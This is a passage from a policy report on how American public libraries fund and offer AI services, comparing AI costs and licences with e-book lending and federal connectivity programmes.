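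In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator that oversees E-Rate, voted to advance a proposal on whether to end the programme or limit it to rural areas, according to the American Library Association (2026). The stated concerns are children's screen time and whether E-Rate has already achieved its purpose. In a fact sheet quoted by Broadband Communities, the FCC asks whether the programme should be "limited or sunset to reflect today's extensive connectivity rates".

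High connectivity is a poor reason to stop subsidizing internet connections, because they have to be paid for every month. NPR's *No internet, no screen time?* (2026) cites San Bernardino County in California, which has built its network across 20,000 square miles of mountain and desert but still gets monthly bills. Ending E-Rate would hurt the poorest places most, because they get the largest discounts. A library with a 90% discount pays $100 of a $1,000 bill, so its cost would rise tenfold, while a library with a 20% discount pays $800 and would pay 25% more. The Florida study gives the FCC a better argument, since it suggests that the subsidy does little for school performance, but it did not examine libraries, whose adult patrons use the connection for other things.

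The E-Rate discounts continue while the FCC decides the programme's future. In September, *Trump's support for AI in schools could be undercut* (Meltzer, 2026) reported that the commission was still considering whether to end E-Rate or make schools limit screen time in return for the money. In mid-October, schools and libraries were still pleading with it not to end the programme, according to Slashdot's *Schools Across US Protest FCC Plan That Could Disconnect Kids From Internet* (2026).

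### Internet to take home

A Wi-Fi hotspot is a small device that connects a laptop to the internet over the mobile phone network. Libraries lend them to people who have no broadband at home, or who can't get to the library while it is open. In July 2024 the FCC let E-Rate pay for them, starting with the funding year that began in July 2025. More than 800 libraries and schools asked for a total of $34.2 million, or about $43,000 each on average, according to the American Library Association's *Frequently Asked Questions on the FCC's Recent Reversal*.

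On 30 September 2025 the FCC, by then under a Republican majority, voted 2–1 to reverse its 2024 decision to fund hotspots and deny every pending request. The dispute is over how to read a law that directs the commission to enhance access to information services for "classrooms" and "libraries". In 2024 the FCC had reasoned that a hotspot which connects a patron to digital learning enhances access for the library, wherever the patron is. The FCC's *Addressing the Homework Gap through the E-Rate Program* (2025) rejects that as inconsistent with the best reading of the law. The commission also stopped funding Wi-Fi on school buses that day. Brendan Carr, the chairman, applied the same reasoning to the buses, and Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Stops E-Rate Funding for Off-Campus Wi-Fi* (2025) quotes him as saying that a school bus is neither a classroom nor a library.

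The legal argument reflects a disagreement about whether a library is a building or a service. The question would come up again if Congress or the FCC subsidised library AI, because patrons could use a hosted model at home with a library card. A subsidy that covered only use inside the library would exclude people who are housebound or work long shifts.

Library and education groups asked the FCC to reconsider, but the repeal took effect on 20 February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). E-Rate never paid for the hotspots, so nobody can study what a year of that lending would have achieved. The number of applications shows that libraries wanted the devices, but not what patrons would have gained from them. A later commission could restore the funding, which it could not have done if Congress had cancelled the 2024 rule itself, as the Senate voted to do in May 2025.

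The American Library Association warned that libraries that had already signed contracts without a clause making them depend on E-Rate money were probably liable for the whole amount. The FCC noted in its order that the programme pays year by year and that a multi-year contract does not guarantee funding for later years. A library that uses a grant to buy a three-year AI subscription would run the same risk, and should insist on a clause making the contract depend on the grant.

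### Grants for training and new projects

Teaching people to use the internet has proved even harder to fund than connecting them. In 2021 Congress passed the Digital Equity Act, which provided $2.75 billion for devices, training and personal help getting online. Some planned projects would have paid for digital navigators, who sit down with people and help them choose a connection, set up a device or fill in an online form. In May 2025 President Trump called the act unconstitutional, and the Commerce Department cancelled the grants. The National Digital Inclusion Alliance, a nonprofit that lost its grant, sued in October 2025.

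IMLS nearly disappeared the same year. It is the only federal agency dedicated to funding libraries, and its grants help pay for services such as loans between libraries, e-books and experimental projects. In March 2025 Trump ordered the agency cut to the minimum required by law. The administration then put 85% of its staff on paid leave, dissolved its board and curtailed its grants, according to Publishers Weekly. Twenty-one states sued. On 21 November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island struck down the dismantling and permanently barred it, and IMLS restored its grants in December. The government appealed, then dropped the appeal in April 2026, according to the American Library Association's *Trump administration withdraws appeal, securing historic victory for libraries and IMLS* (2026).

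Congress also refused to close the agency and slightly increased its funding in the 2026 budget, as American Libraries' *Federal Funding for Libraries Prevails* (2026) reports. The total was $291.8 million, according to USA Art News' *IMLS Spared in Legal Battle*. That is about 2% of what local governments spend on libraries, but it can pay for experiments that a town council would hesitate to fund, such as a first AI service.

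IMLS is operating again and took applications for 2027 grants until 13 November. It may not have the money to award them, because the president's 2027 budget again proposes giving the agency nothing and Congress has not yet settled its funding. The stopgap law funding the government expires on 11 December 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520*, 2026).

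## How libraries offer AI to the public now

A few American libraries provide AI models for patrons to use. Many more hold talks and classes about the chatbots that companies already offer free. The Institute of Museum and Library Services (IMLS) has paid for some of this teaching and for a three-year study of it, so the agency's uncertain budget affects both.

### From a question to an answer

Several things have to work before a library's chatbot can help a tenant with an eviction notice. *The Life of a Chat*, a draft guide from Public AI, follows a question through the Public AI Inference Utility, a chat website that the American nonprofit Metagov runs using models from Switzerland and Singapore. Metagov is also the parent organisation of the Public AI Libraries Project, so the site is a fair example of what a library might offer.

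The tenant first creates an account with a username and password, or signs in through Google. This may stop someone who has no email address, and Metagov's *Terms and Privacy* excludes anyone under 18. A tenant who forgets to sign out on a shared computer leaves the account open to the next person, unless the library's software clears the session.

People then ask their question, often leaving out the most important facts, such as their state or the date on the notice, and including irrelevant ones, such as the landlord's name. The software adds any system prompt, which may include an instruction to ask for missing facts, and sends everything to a computer that runs the model. A badly written system prompt can make the model refuse all legal questions, even a request to explain a word in the notice.

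Public AI sends a user's question either to the model developer's computers or to its own copy of the model, depending on which model the user picked and how busy the service is. Several organisations donate the computing power. Metagov doesn't guarantee any level of availability, so someone with a deadline might find the site down.

The AI's answer may be fluent and wrong. Metagov tells users not to rely on AI answers alone for decisions about housing or the law. This is sound advice, but the tenant may have nobody else to ask. A librarian can't give legal advice, but can open the court's page on notice periods or find the legal aid office's phone number. Although staff will notice a patron who can't sign in, they probably won't notice one who signs in easily but leaves with the wrong deadline.

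The site then saves the conversation, and the tenant can return to it, export it or delete it. Deletion takes up to 30 days, and Metagov keeps backups for 90 days. It doesn't encrypt stored conversations, and it asks people not to use the service for sensitive data, which would rule out most eviction notices. Its terms also let it give vetted academic researchers raw copies of conversations, including usernames and email addresses, unless the user opts out. *The Life of a Chat*, however, states that the initial launch doesn't include private research access. A library should find out which is true before putting the site on its computers. The terms cover the website and don't mention library workstations, so Metagov may have agreed to different terms with libraries.

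### BrAIny in Weber County

Weber County runs all of these steps on its own machines. BrAIny draws on several open models. Patrons have accounts, so the machines presumably store their conversations until the patrons delete them. Reeder, the IT manager, says the system's design, not just a policy, keeps staff out of those accounts. If so, it protects patrons better than a rule, which a new director could change. An outside engineer could check this by creating a test account and trying to read it from the server with an administrator's password.

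The library has trained staff to help people start using BrAIny. In June, Reeder told the county commission that staff show patrons how to give it a role, a task and some boundaries. His example for a high school student told BrAIny to act as a tutor and said "Don't give me the answers". He also had examples for a veteran and a small business owner. Patrons write part of what a system prompt would usually contain. Our tenant might tell BrAIny to explain the notice in plain words, ask for any missing dates and avoid guessing at deadlines. The library has also added content guardrails, which Reeder described only as keeping conversations appropriate and on task.

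Reeder presents BrAIny as a way to prepare for a meeting with a professional, and staff tell patrons that it can be wrong. This is a sensible use for a model weaker than the commercial ones. If BrAIny gives the tenant a bad question to ask a lawyer, the lawyer can correct it in a minute, whereas a bad argument in a court filing might lose the case. But this use helps only tenants who can get a lawyer. Reeder also said people who learn on BrAIny are building skills they can use on ChatGPT or Copilot. That is plausible, but BrAIny had been open for only about five weeks when he said it.

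Nielsen's article on BrAIny doesn't name the models or give the cost or the number of users. Outsiders can test an open model only if they know which one to download. Without the cost, another county can't tell whether buying hardware would be cheaper than paying for a hosted model by the token.

The hardware might not need to be large. If Weber County's branches open about 60 hours a week and each computer session lasts about an hour, the 161,000 yearly sessions come to about 50 people at a time. If one in ten of them used BrAIny, the system would have about five users at once, most of them reading or typing at any given moment. People using their own laptops would add to that demand. Staffing may be harder to copy, since many libraries have no IT specialist to keep such a system running.

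### The Public AI Libraries pilot

The Public AI Libraries Project, by contrast, gives libraries tools that run elsewhere. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Building Public AI with Libraries* (2026), the Library of Congress, Metagov and the advocacy group Public Knowledge launched the pilot with the state libraries of Utah and New Jersey. They invited six to eight libraries to take part in 2025–2026, and the Civic Tech Field Guide listed the project as active in May 2026. The project describes its team as four technologists and three librarians.

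Patrons ask staff for the AI workstation or tools. Public AI's menu includes its own chatbot, Replit for writing software, Midjourney for images, Suno for music, RunwayML for video, Gamma for presentations and Edison for scientific research. Users can propose new features and vote on them. Most of the tools are for making things, and the project compares the service to a makerspace, a room where libraries provide equipment such as 3D printers. Someone starting a small business could make a logo and a short video without paying for two subscriptions. A tenant facing eviction would need only the chatbot, but under the website's terms should not enter the eviction notice into it. Teenagers might enjoy the music and video tools most, but they are too young to use the chatbot if those terms apply in libraries.

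BrAIny appears to be separate from this pilot, even though the Utah State Library is a partner in the pilot. BrAIny runs on county hardware with no internet access, while the pilot's tools are online services. Nielsen's account of BrAIny also doesn't mention the pilot or its partners.

Neither the project's own description nor the directory entry names the libraries participating in the pilot or gives usage figures. Since the pilot bundles seven tools, even a count of how many patrons opened each one, and how many used it again, would help other libraries decide which are worth paying for.

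A library can also work with a single company. In September 2026, the library district in Pueblo, Colorado, announced a partnership with BoodleBox, a commercial platform for learning and working with AI (Smith, 2026, *Pueblo Library District partners with AI platform, BoodleBox*). The district said the purpose was AI literacy, which suggests that it sees access to the platform partly as a way to teach people about AI.

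### Chatbots that answer questions about the library

Some library chatbots have the much narrower job of telling people when the library opens or where to look for a book or an article. Carnegie Mellon's ScottAI is one example. Haoyong Lan, a science librarian, built it with coding help from a master's student and launched it in July 2025. An earlier chatbot, Ask Andy, was less capable and made users choose from fixed menus. ScottAI had 1,414 sessions in its first year, about four a day. It wrongly told one user that the libraries had an audiobook streaming service.

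The first version of ScottAI searched the libraries' web pages and frequently asked questions, but could not reliably detect outdated pages. After the audiobook mistake, Lan used a Google tool for building AI agents to connect ScottAI to live sources, including the catalogue, the list of databases and the university archives. Librarians write notes on what each source contains and when to use it, so that ScottAI searches the right one. They also try to make ScottAI fail by asking it questions from their own subjects. Some of these tests exposed outdated web pages, which staff then corrected.

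ScottAI now sometimes recovers when its first search fails. CMU Libraries describe a user who wanted research by Charles M. Eastman on the digital modelling of buildings. The first search returned the newspaper columnist Charles M. Blow. ScottAI asked the user for clarification and eventually suggested a specialised index of research on computer-aided architecture, which the user hadn't known to ask for.

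In a similar trial, BiblioCommons, a company that makes library software, worked with four public libraries on a system that used their websites to answer common questions. In a press release republished by Library Technology Guides, the company reported that the system did well on clear factual questions but that the quality of its responses needed more work. The company has an interest in good results, so its admission that the responses needed work is more informative than its praise.

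Librarians can catch these mistakes because they know their own library, and a wrong answer usually wastes only a few minutes of the user's time. But if a tenant asks a general chatbot whether 41 days' notice is enough, the librarians may not know the answer either, and a mistake could lead to the tenant losing their home. Running a website chatbot well therefore teaches library staff something about maintaining sources and testing answers, but little about whether they can safely offer a general chatbot.

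### Classes and demonstrations

Most library work on AI so far has been teaching. The University at Albany's Center for Technology in Government has studied this work since 2023 with the Urban Libraries Council, an association of large library systems. The study received a three-year grant of $637,470 from the Institute of Museum and Library Services, according to the university's *CTG UAlbany Examines Libraries' Role in AI* (2023). The researchers planned to review existing programmes, study four libraries closely, survey libraries nationally and write a guide for staff.

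For the scan in *Empowering Communities*, Huang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) searched the publications of three library associations, the websites of the council's 173 members and then the wider web. Between November 2023 and February 2024 they found 91 AI events and activities in the United States and Canada, and they reviewed the 80 American ones. These either raised awareness, through talks, exhibitions and podcasts, or built skills, through courses and workshops. Many were one-off events. The scan concentrated on urban libraries, which are more likely to run such programmes, and it covered only activities mentioned online. It is also nearly three years old, so 80 is a poor guide to how many exist today.

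People can learn from a single talk that chatbots make things up, but one talk is unlikely to give them the habit of questioning an answer and going back to the model. Huang and colleagues recommended longer, structured programmes. They also recommended designing some for marginalised groups, because decisions that companies and agencies make with AI affect these groups disproportionately.

New Jersey's AI Library Learning Network gives five library systems a shared curriculum, training and continuing support, so that each doesn't have to write its own courses. Education Awards' *New Jersey launches library based AI literacy network* lists courses including an introduction called AI for All and one for jobseekers, and names Microsoft's TechSpark programme as a supporter. The New Jersey State Library also has a federal grant to develop public AI training with the state library systems of Montana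 and Hawai'i. IMLS's *New Jersey State Library* describes the aim as a model other places can copy.

*How libraries can help the public engage with AI* (Route Fifty, 2026) quotes Mila Gascó-Hernández, research director of the Albany centre, as saying that libraries across the country now help people move from knowing about AI to using it and making decisions about it. In the same article, Sam Helmick, then president of the American Library Association, argues that such teaching can help governments because communities become more open to public uses of AI once they understand the benefits and harms. That may often be true, but some people who learn how a benefits agency uses AI will like it less. A library that teaches the subject well should be content with either result.

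Library staff have noticed this difficulty. The American Library Association (2026) published the chat log of an online meeting about AI held that January. One participant was struggling to find a programme that explained AI "without just promoting its use". Another had hosted a speaker who frightened the audience, while a third had held several well-received sessions. One who works with both teenagers and adults wrote that the adults asked how to use AI, while the teenagers asked how to decide whether using it was ethical. These remarks come from people who chose to attend a meeting on AI, so they can't show what patrons in general want, but they suggest that one introductory class won't suit everyone.

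### Staff time and skill

The most detailed account of what teaching AI requires comes from Frisco, Texas. *Empowering Communities* (Gascó-Hernández, Sari and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the Albany project, draws on interviews of about an hour each with nine library staff and two outside partners. Frisco's library began in 2018 with kits for programming a voice-controlled speaker. It now teaches classes on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other tools, and on subjects such as career planning and online scams.

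It also holds pop-ups, where staff set up a monitor and laptops somewhere busy, such as the lobby, and spend about 45 minutes showing passers-by what AI can do. One pop-up taught people to tell AI images from ones made by people, and another helped them trace their family history. Nobody has to register, so a pop-up can reach people who feel no need for AI and would never sign up for a class. The report warns that the format doesn't always work and that many communities may prefer structured, sit-down lessons with practice. A library could reasonably use pop-ups to find people for its classes.

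Demand in Frisco has been high, with an average of 20 people in each class. But the city's median household income is above $140,000 and more than 65% of its adults aged 25 and over have a degree, so its residents belong to the groups that already use AI most. Staff find it hard to reach poorer residents, some of whom may not know that the classes are free. High attendance in Frisco is therefore weak evidence that a class in a poor rural county would fill or attract the people there who most need it.

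Staff time is the scarcest resource. Staff estimated that planning one activity can take about ten hours, before any teaching. For a class of 20, that is half an hour of preparation per person. Teaching the same class four times would cut this to under eight minutes, but staff also said that material can go out of date within a month. Reaching 1% of Frisco's roughly 247,000 residents would take 124 classes of 20. New Jersey's shared curriculum makes sense because one group can plan and update the material for many libraries.

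Staff skill also limits what libraries can offer. Most librarians have no background in computing, and some in Frisco doubted that they knew enough to lead a discussion about AI. They have learned partly through online courses, which can be free but take hours away from other work. The American Library Association's *Artificial Intelligence* page collects sample policies and training materials for library staff, and the Public Library Association and Microsoft offer them free AI training.

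Frisco's classes mostly use free versions of AI tools because subscriptions are expensive and staff want people to be able to continue at home without paying. As a result, teachers can't fully demonstrate what the better versions do, and patrons can't try them. A service like BrAIny could let a class practise without hitting a usage limit, but a library that buys such a service will still need someone to show people how to use it.

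### Evidence of results

There is almost no evidence yet on whether any of this leaves patrons better off. Frisco's staff believe that their programmes reduce fear of AI, build useful skills and bring new people into the library. They may be right, since they see patrons every week, but the researchers interviewed no patrons there and didn't test what anyone had learned. Attendance is evidence that people were interested, but not that they later used AI well or sensibly decided against it.

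The Albany project hasn't yet filled this gap. CTG UAlbany's *Publications and Presentations* listed no results from the national survey as of May 2026. In September, University at Albany's *UAlbany Study Examines Public Library AI Programs* (2026) reported that the research suggests libraries can play an important role in helping people evaluate AI and take part in decisions about it. That is a judgement about what libraries could do, which is easier to support than a finding about what they have achieved. Another study began in North Carolina in summer 2026 and will run through 2028. UNC-Chapel Hill's *Carolina launches study on libraries and generative AI in local communities* (2026) lists its subjects as local needs, libraries' capacity and communities' views of AI, so this study too may reveal more about what people want than about what a service does for them.

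Results will be hard to measure for the most private services. If Weber County's staff can't read BrAIny's conversations, they can't check whether its answers to patrons were right. They could still count sessions, test it with their own questions, and call patrons a month later if they had agreed to a follow-up. A tenant, for example, could tell them whether the court accepted the reply and whether BrAIny had given the right deadline.

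## What e-book lending shows about licences and costs

A library that offers AI has to keep paying for it, as public libraries have long done for e-books. E-books usually cost libraries far more than printed books, and most e-book licences expire. Publishers charge in several ways, and AI companies use close equivalents, so libraries' experience with e-books is a useful guide to how their AI costs might change.

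### Why libraries license e-books

Under American copyright law, a publisher loses most of its control over a printed copy when it first sells that copy. A library that buys the copy may lend it, resell it or give it away without permission. Lending an e-book, however, means making a new copy of the file on the reader's device, which requires the copyright holder's permission. The library therefore signs a licence in which the publisher sets the price and lending conditions.

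The Internet Archive, an American nonprofit digital library, tried to apply the rule for print to digital copies. It scanned printed books and lent no more scans of a title at a time than it had printed copies, a practice called controlled digital lending. Four large publishers sued in 2020 over 127 books, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive*. The Internet Archive argued that its lending was fair use, the exception that permits some copying without permission. A federal appeals court unanimously rejected that argument in September 2024, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) reported. The Internet Archive did not take the case to the Supreme Court, so the ruling stands. Boston College's *Appeals Court Rules in Internet Archive Controlled Digital Lending Case* calls the future of large-scale controlled digital lending "bleak".

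### How publishers charge

Most e-book licences let only one patron read a copy at a time, as with a printed book. Libraries can sometimes buy such a copy permanently. The Independent Publishers Group sells libraries e-books from dozens of publishers outright, at the ordinary consumer price, according to a New York Times article reprinted in Connecticut House Democrats' *The New York Times Featured My Law Helping Libraries on E-Books* (2025). The largest publishers mostly offer metered licences, which expire after a set time or number of loans.

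The same article reports that the library system of Whatcom County, Washington, pays $51.99 to lend *Fahrenheit 451* as an e-book to one patron at a time for two years. That is enough time for about 35 three-week loans, so each loan costs about $1.50 if the e-book is always out, about $3 if it is out half the time, and more than $10 if only five people borrow it. Connecticut libraries pay about $15 for a typical printed book, according to *Connecticut libraries face rising e-book costs as new law remains inactive* (Casola, 2026). Over 35 loans that is 43 cents each, and the library can keep lending the book afterwards.

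Other licences expire after a set number of loans, often 26. Casola reports that an e-book licence in Connecticut can cost $56 to $78, or $2.15 to $3 per loan over 26 loans. A cap on loans suits a book that a few people want each year, because the licence isn't used up when nobody is borrowing the book, while a time limit suits a book in constant demand. Librarians have to guess the demand before they buy. Some licences have both limits and end at whichever comes first.

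Misjudging demand is most expensive with bestsellers. Suppose 100 people want a new novel and the library wants to lend it to all of them within six months. One licence allows about nine three-week loans in that time, so the library needs 12 licences. At $51.99 each, these cost $624, or more than $6 a reader, and they may go unused for the remaining 18 months of their term. If the library buys only one licence, it will expire before the last 65 people in the queue can borrow the book.

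Under pay-per-use, a library pays for each loan and nothing in advance, so it doesn't have to guess demand before it pays. Patrons can borrow without waiting. Hoopla, an app for borrowing e-books, audiobooks and films, works this way. The library's bill depends on how much patrons borrow, which the library can't control unless it sets a limit.

### What libraries have paid

Jennie Pu, who directs the public library in Hoboken, New Jersey, told PhillyVoice (2026) that libraries pay three to five times the consumer price for licences that expire. The Rhode Island Library Association puts the highest mark-ups at ten times, and the average licence at $73 for an e-book and $85 for an audiobook, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Assembly passes bill to help libraries provide audio books, e-books* (2026). Pu and the association are campaigning for lower prices, but the individual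 prices they cite are consistent with these figures.

Connecticut's libraries spend about $7 million a year on e-books and audiobooks, or roughly $2 per resident. Casola reports that electronic items grew from 10.3% of the state's library loans in 2019 to 23% in 2025. Spending more doesn't necessarily build a larger collection. Straight Arrow News' *The digital library dilemma* reports that the public library in Spokane, Washington, has spent $3.3 million on 87,000 digital copies since 2012, and fewer than half of the titles are still available.

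Patrons mostly notice the wait for e-books. Ellen Paul, executive director of the Connecticut Library Consortium, told the New York Times that some waits exceed six months. At one point, about 1,500 people in Rhode Island were waiting for digital copies of one novel, *The Correspondent*. Castro (2026) reports that the state's libraries had already spent more than $3,400 on licences for it and would have needed another $2,300 to serve everyone waiting. Many of the licences they had bought expire at the end of 2026.

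Pay-per-use services such as Hoopla have no queues, but some libraries can't afford them. Rochester, New York, ended Hoopla for city residents on 1 July 2026 (Singleton, 2026, *Rochester Public Library to eliminate Hoopla, citing budget costs*). Salina, Kansas, ended it on 30 November, and its library called the model "no longer fiscally sustainable" (Salina Post, 2026, *Salina Public Library transitions from Hoopla to Sunflower eLibrary (Libby)*). Salina is moving most of the money to a collection shared by Kansas libraries, where each loan costs less but patrons have to wait for popular titles.

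### What publishers and authors reply

A library e-book downloads in seconds and never wears out, unlike a printed copy, which also takes a trip to borrow. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, told the New York Times that waiting to borrow an e-book is "the only friction" left that might lead a reader to buy it instead. She added that authors need the sales. Authors in the Guild's 2023 survey had a median income from books of $10,000 a year.

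The Guild and the Association of American Publishers (AAP) paid the consultancy Secretariat Advisors to measure how far library e-books replace sales. The AAP's *New Study Analyzes the Impact of Library E-Lending on Commercial Book Markets*, released in September 2026, reports that consumer sales of printed books fell by 0.85% to 1% for each percentage-point rise in e-books' share in public libraries. Secretariat's economists also found that library loans of bestselling e-books replaced purchases instead of leading readers to buy.

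Courtney (2026), in *New Joint Statement*, writes that the economists misunderstood how groups of libraries share e-books and so overstated the number available by a factor of 48. If 48 libraries share one copy and each lists it, for example, counting the listings gives 48 copies. An error of that size would make the estimated effect on sales unreliable, though library loans could still replace some purchases. Kyle Courtney, a lawyer and librarian, also has a stake in the answer, because he founded the eBook Study Group, which drafts the state bills that publishers oppose.

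DIW Econ's *The economic impact of e-lending in public libraries* supports the publishers' study with evidence from Germany, where publishers hold some new e-books back from libraries for a time. It concludes that ending this practice would reduce sales revenue. Lending therefore probably reduces bestseller sales somewhat, while little-known books may gain readers from it. In *Study Analyzes the Impact of Library E-Lending on Commercial Book Markets*, the Authors Guild proposes that libraries buy less popular books at or near consumer prices with few restrictions, while bestsellers stay expensive or arrive late. That would help libraries build broader collections, but it would not shorten the wait for bestsellers such as *The Correspondent*, which 1,500 people are waiting to borrow.

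The Guild also blames the distributor. It says that about 90% of North American public libraries use OverDrive, the company behind the Libby app, and that OverDrive takes half of what a library pays for a licence. At that rate, OverDrive would keep about $26 of a $51.99 licence. The Guild complains that state lawmakers have looked only at what publishers charge.

### What states have tried

Maryland passed a law in 2021 requiring any publisher that licensed e-books to the public to offer them to libraries on "reasonable terms", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's opinion in *Association of American Publishers, Inc. v. Frosh* (2022). The association sued. The state argued that the law required publishers only to offer licences, but the judge saw no real difference between that and requiring them to grant licences, because a publisher that refused faced penalties,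 Publishers Weekly reported. In June 2022 the court declared the law unconstitutional and unenforceable because it conflicted with federal copyright law. New York's governor had vetoed a similar bill in 2021.

In 2025 Connecticut restricted what its own libraries may sign, rather than telling publishers what to offer. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Prohibiting Libraries from Agreeing to Certain Terms* (2025) bars a library from accepting a licence that expires after a set time unless the publisher also offers a permanent or pay-per-use one on reasonable terms. It also bars libraries from agreeing to keep the terms secret from other libraries in the state. The act expressly allows a limit of one reader at a time, although Straight Arrow News reported that it would end that limit.

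Banning libraries from signing bad contracts helps only if publishers would rather change the contract than lose the customer. The Authors Guild has warned that publishers might leave Connecticut, and they could probably do without a market of 3.6 million people. Connecticut's law therefore takes effect only once other states with a combined population of at least seven million have enacted substantially similar laws, which has not yet happened.

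Rhode Island's version became law on 18 June 2026 without the governor's signature. According to Castro, it bars prices above what the public pays and also bars per-loan fees, which Connecticut accepts as an alternative to an expiring licence. It takes effect only after at least four other states with a combined ten million people have passed similar laws.

New Jersey's bill could bring Connecticut's law into force by itself, because the state has more than nine million residents. Albanese (2026) reported in *The Queue* that an Assembly committee approved the bill in October and a Senate committee scheduled it for 30 November. As introduced, it would forbid publishers from imposing the disputed terms and make those terms a violation of the state's consumer fraud law. This approach is closer to Maryland's than Connecticut's is, and may be easier to challenge. Illinois's bill passed the lower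 house 99–0 in April and awaits legal review in the Senate. Even if both bills became law, Rhode Island would presumably need one more state, with Connecticut counting as the third.

Publishers still oppose these laws. Albanese reports that Penguin Random House, Macmillan and Sourcebooks back a new nonprofit whose lobbyists have opposed the bills in both states. The AAP maintains that all such laws conflict with federal copyright law. Courtney answers that the new laws regulate contracts and public spending, which are matters for the states. Neither Connecticut's law nor Rhode Island's is in force, so no court can settle the question there, but Paul expects a lawsuit if Connecticut's takes effect. Five years after Maryland passed its law, libraries have not yet obtained better terms from any of these measures.

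### What a session with AI costs

AI companies that charge by the token are using pay-per-use. The cost of a session is:

(input tokens × price per input token) + (output tokens × price per output token)

The input grows faster than people expect, because the software normally sends the whole conversation to the model again with every new question. If a patron uploads a document of D tokens and asks n questions of q tokens each, and each visible answer has v tokens, the total input is:

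nD + qn(n + 1)/2 + vn(n − 1)/2

The tenant's eviction notice and twelve-page lease come to about 6,000 words, or 8,000 tokens. The tenant asks ten questions of 100 tokens each, and each answer has 400 visible tokens and 1,600 tokens of hidden reasoning. With each new question, the software resends both documents and the earlier questions and visible answers, but not the hidden reasoning. The input totals 103,500 tokens, of which the documents account for 80,000, the questions for 5,500 and the earlier answers for 18,000. The output is 20,000 tokens.

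The table applies the formula to Weber County's 161,000 yearly computer sessions. GPT-6 Luna is priced at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40. The short session is a single exchange with 2,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. The last column assumes one computer user in ten opens the AI service.

| Session | Model | Cost per session | All 161,000 sessions | One session in ten |
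|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Luna | 0.17 cents | $270 | $27 |
| Short | Astra | 14 cents | $21,900 | $2,190 |
| Long | Luna | 2 cents | $3,280 | $328 |
| Long | Astra | $1.63 | $262,000 | $26,200 |

The long Astra session costs about as much as one loan of *Fahrenheit 451* from a licence in constant use. If every computer session in the county were like it, the bill would be about $1 per resident, half what Connecticut's libraries spend per resident on e-books. These figures exclude the interface, staff, tax and any use from home. They also exclude the discount AI companies often give on text they have just processed, which would lower the cost of sending the lease ten times.

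The choice of model affects the cost far more than anything else in the table, so a library should find out which questions need Astra. If Luna handled nine in ten of the 16,100 long sessions and Astra handled the rest, the yearly bill would be about $2,900 instead of $26,200.

### Seats, tokens or machines

A subscription resembles a metered e-book licence, because the library pays for a period whether or not anyone uses it. A seat at $20 a month costs $20 a session if one patron uses it once that month, and 20 cents a session if 100 patrons each use it once. Weber County would have about five AI users at a time if one computer user in ten used the service. Ten seats would cover busy hours and cost $2,400 a year, or 15 cents a session. At $200 a month per seat, they would cost $24,000 a year, or $1.49 a session.

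That arithmetic works only if the contract lets the library pass a seat from one patron to the next. AI companies generally sell consumer plans for one person's use. If the library had to buy a separate $20-a-month plan for each cardholder, and 5% of the county's roughly 270,000 residents signed up, it would pay $3.2 million a year. That is almost half of what all of Connecticut's libraries spend on e-books. Plans also limit use, and a seat that patrons share all day would reach its limit much sooner than one that a single subscriber uses in the evenings.

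Running an open-weight model on the library's own machine is closer to buying a printed book. Suppose a suitable computer costs $10,000 and lasts four years, its electricity costs $650 a year, and an employee who costs $50 an hour spends four hours a week maintaining it. The total is about $13,600 a year, more than three-quarters of it for the employee's time, or 84 cents per session if there are 16,100 sessions a year. Each further session costs almost nothing until the machine reaches capacity, after which people have to wait or the library has to buy another one.

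On these assumptions, the machine is cheaper than Luna only if patrons hold more than about 670,000 long sessions a year, four times the county's total computer use. It is cheaper than Astra above about 8,400 sessions, but the open model on a $10,000 computer is a substitute for something like Luna, not Astra. A library that buys hardware mainly to save money will probably be disappointed. Weber County's reason, keeping conversations inside the building, is a better one. The cost would be lower than estimated here for a county that already employs someone with time to spare.

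Salina's experience shows the risk of paying by the token without a limit. If the service became popular, the bill would rise in the middle of a budget year, and the library might have to cancel something patrons relied on. Limiting each patron's questions would control spending, but it would cut off the tenant halfway through a reply, just as a free plan does. It would be better to set a monthly budget for the expensive model and switch everyone to a cheaper one when the money runs out. Patrons would then have a worse service for a week or two, but they would still have access.

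### Where AI differs from e-books

Libraries have much more bargaining power over AI than over e-books, because they can choose among suppliers. "Libraries can't go to a competitor for the latest bestseller", Pu told PhillyVoice, and she estimated that five publishers control over 90% of the e-books and audiobooks in high demand. A reader who wants *The Correspondent* won't accept another novel, whereas the tenant probably doesn't mind which company's model explains the notice, as long as the explanation is sound. This advantage will shrink if patrons start to insist on one brand, or if saved conversations and staff habits make it hard to switch suppliers.

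Open-weight models give libraries another option, one they don't have with bestsellers. Subject to the licence, a library can keep its own copy of a model and lawfully let patrons use it, which the Internet Archive could not do with scanned books. A library that prefers a commercial model can still keep an open one in reserve. If the company doubled its price, patrons could use the weaker open model while the library looked for another supplier.

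AI prices are also falling, which affects how long a contract a library should sign. If the price of a given level of AI halves every year, a library that buys one year at a time pays $10,000, then $5,000, then $2,500, or $17,500 in all. A three-year contract at the first year's price costs $30,000. A library that wants a predictable budget could still sign for three years if the contract lowers its price whenever the company lowers its public price.

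AI is harder to bargain over than e-books in one respect. Sending a second reader the same e-book costs a publisher almost nothing, so the queue exists only because the licence requires it. An AI company has to pay for computing every time it answers. If a state ordered publishers to allow more loans, that might affect their sales but wouldn't add much to their costs. An AI company that had to supply unlimited answers at a low fixed price could lose money on every heavy user, which would give it good reason to offer libraries a weaker model or stop serving them.

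States could still copy Connecticut's method and list terms that their libraries may not accept from AI companies. The copyright objection would probably be weaker for a hosted model, since the company supplies answers without giving the library a copy of the model. The most useful rule may be the one against secret terms. A library that buys AI through a reseller should know how much of its payment reaches the company that runs the model, and libraries that can compare prices will notice if one pays twice as much as its neighbour. Libraries don't need a law for this while several companies are competing for their business, because they can refuse to sign contracts that keep the price secret.

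## National programmes that give everyone an AI service

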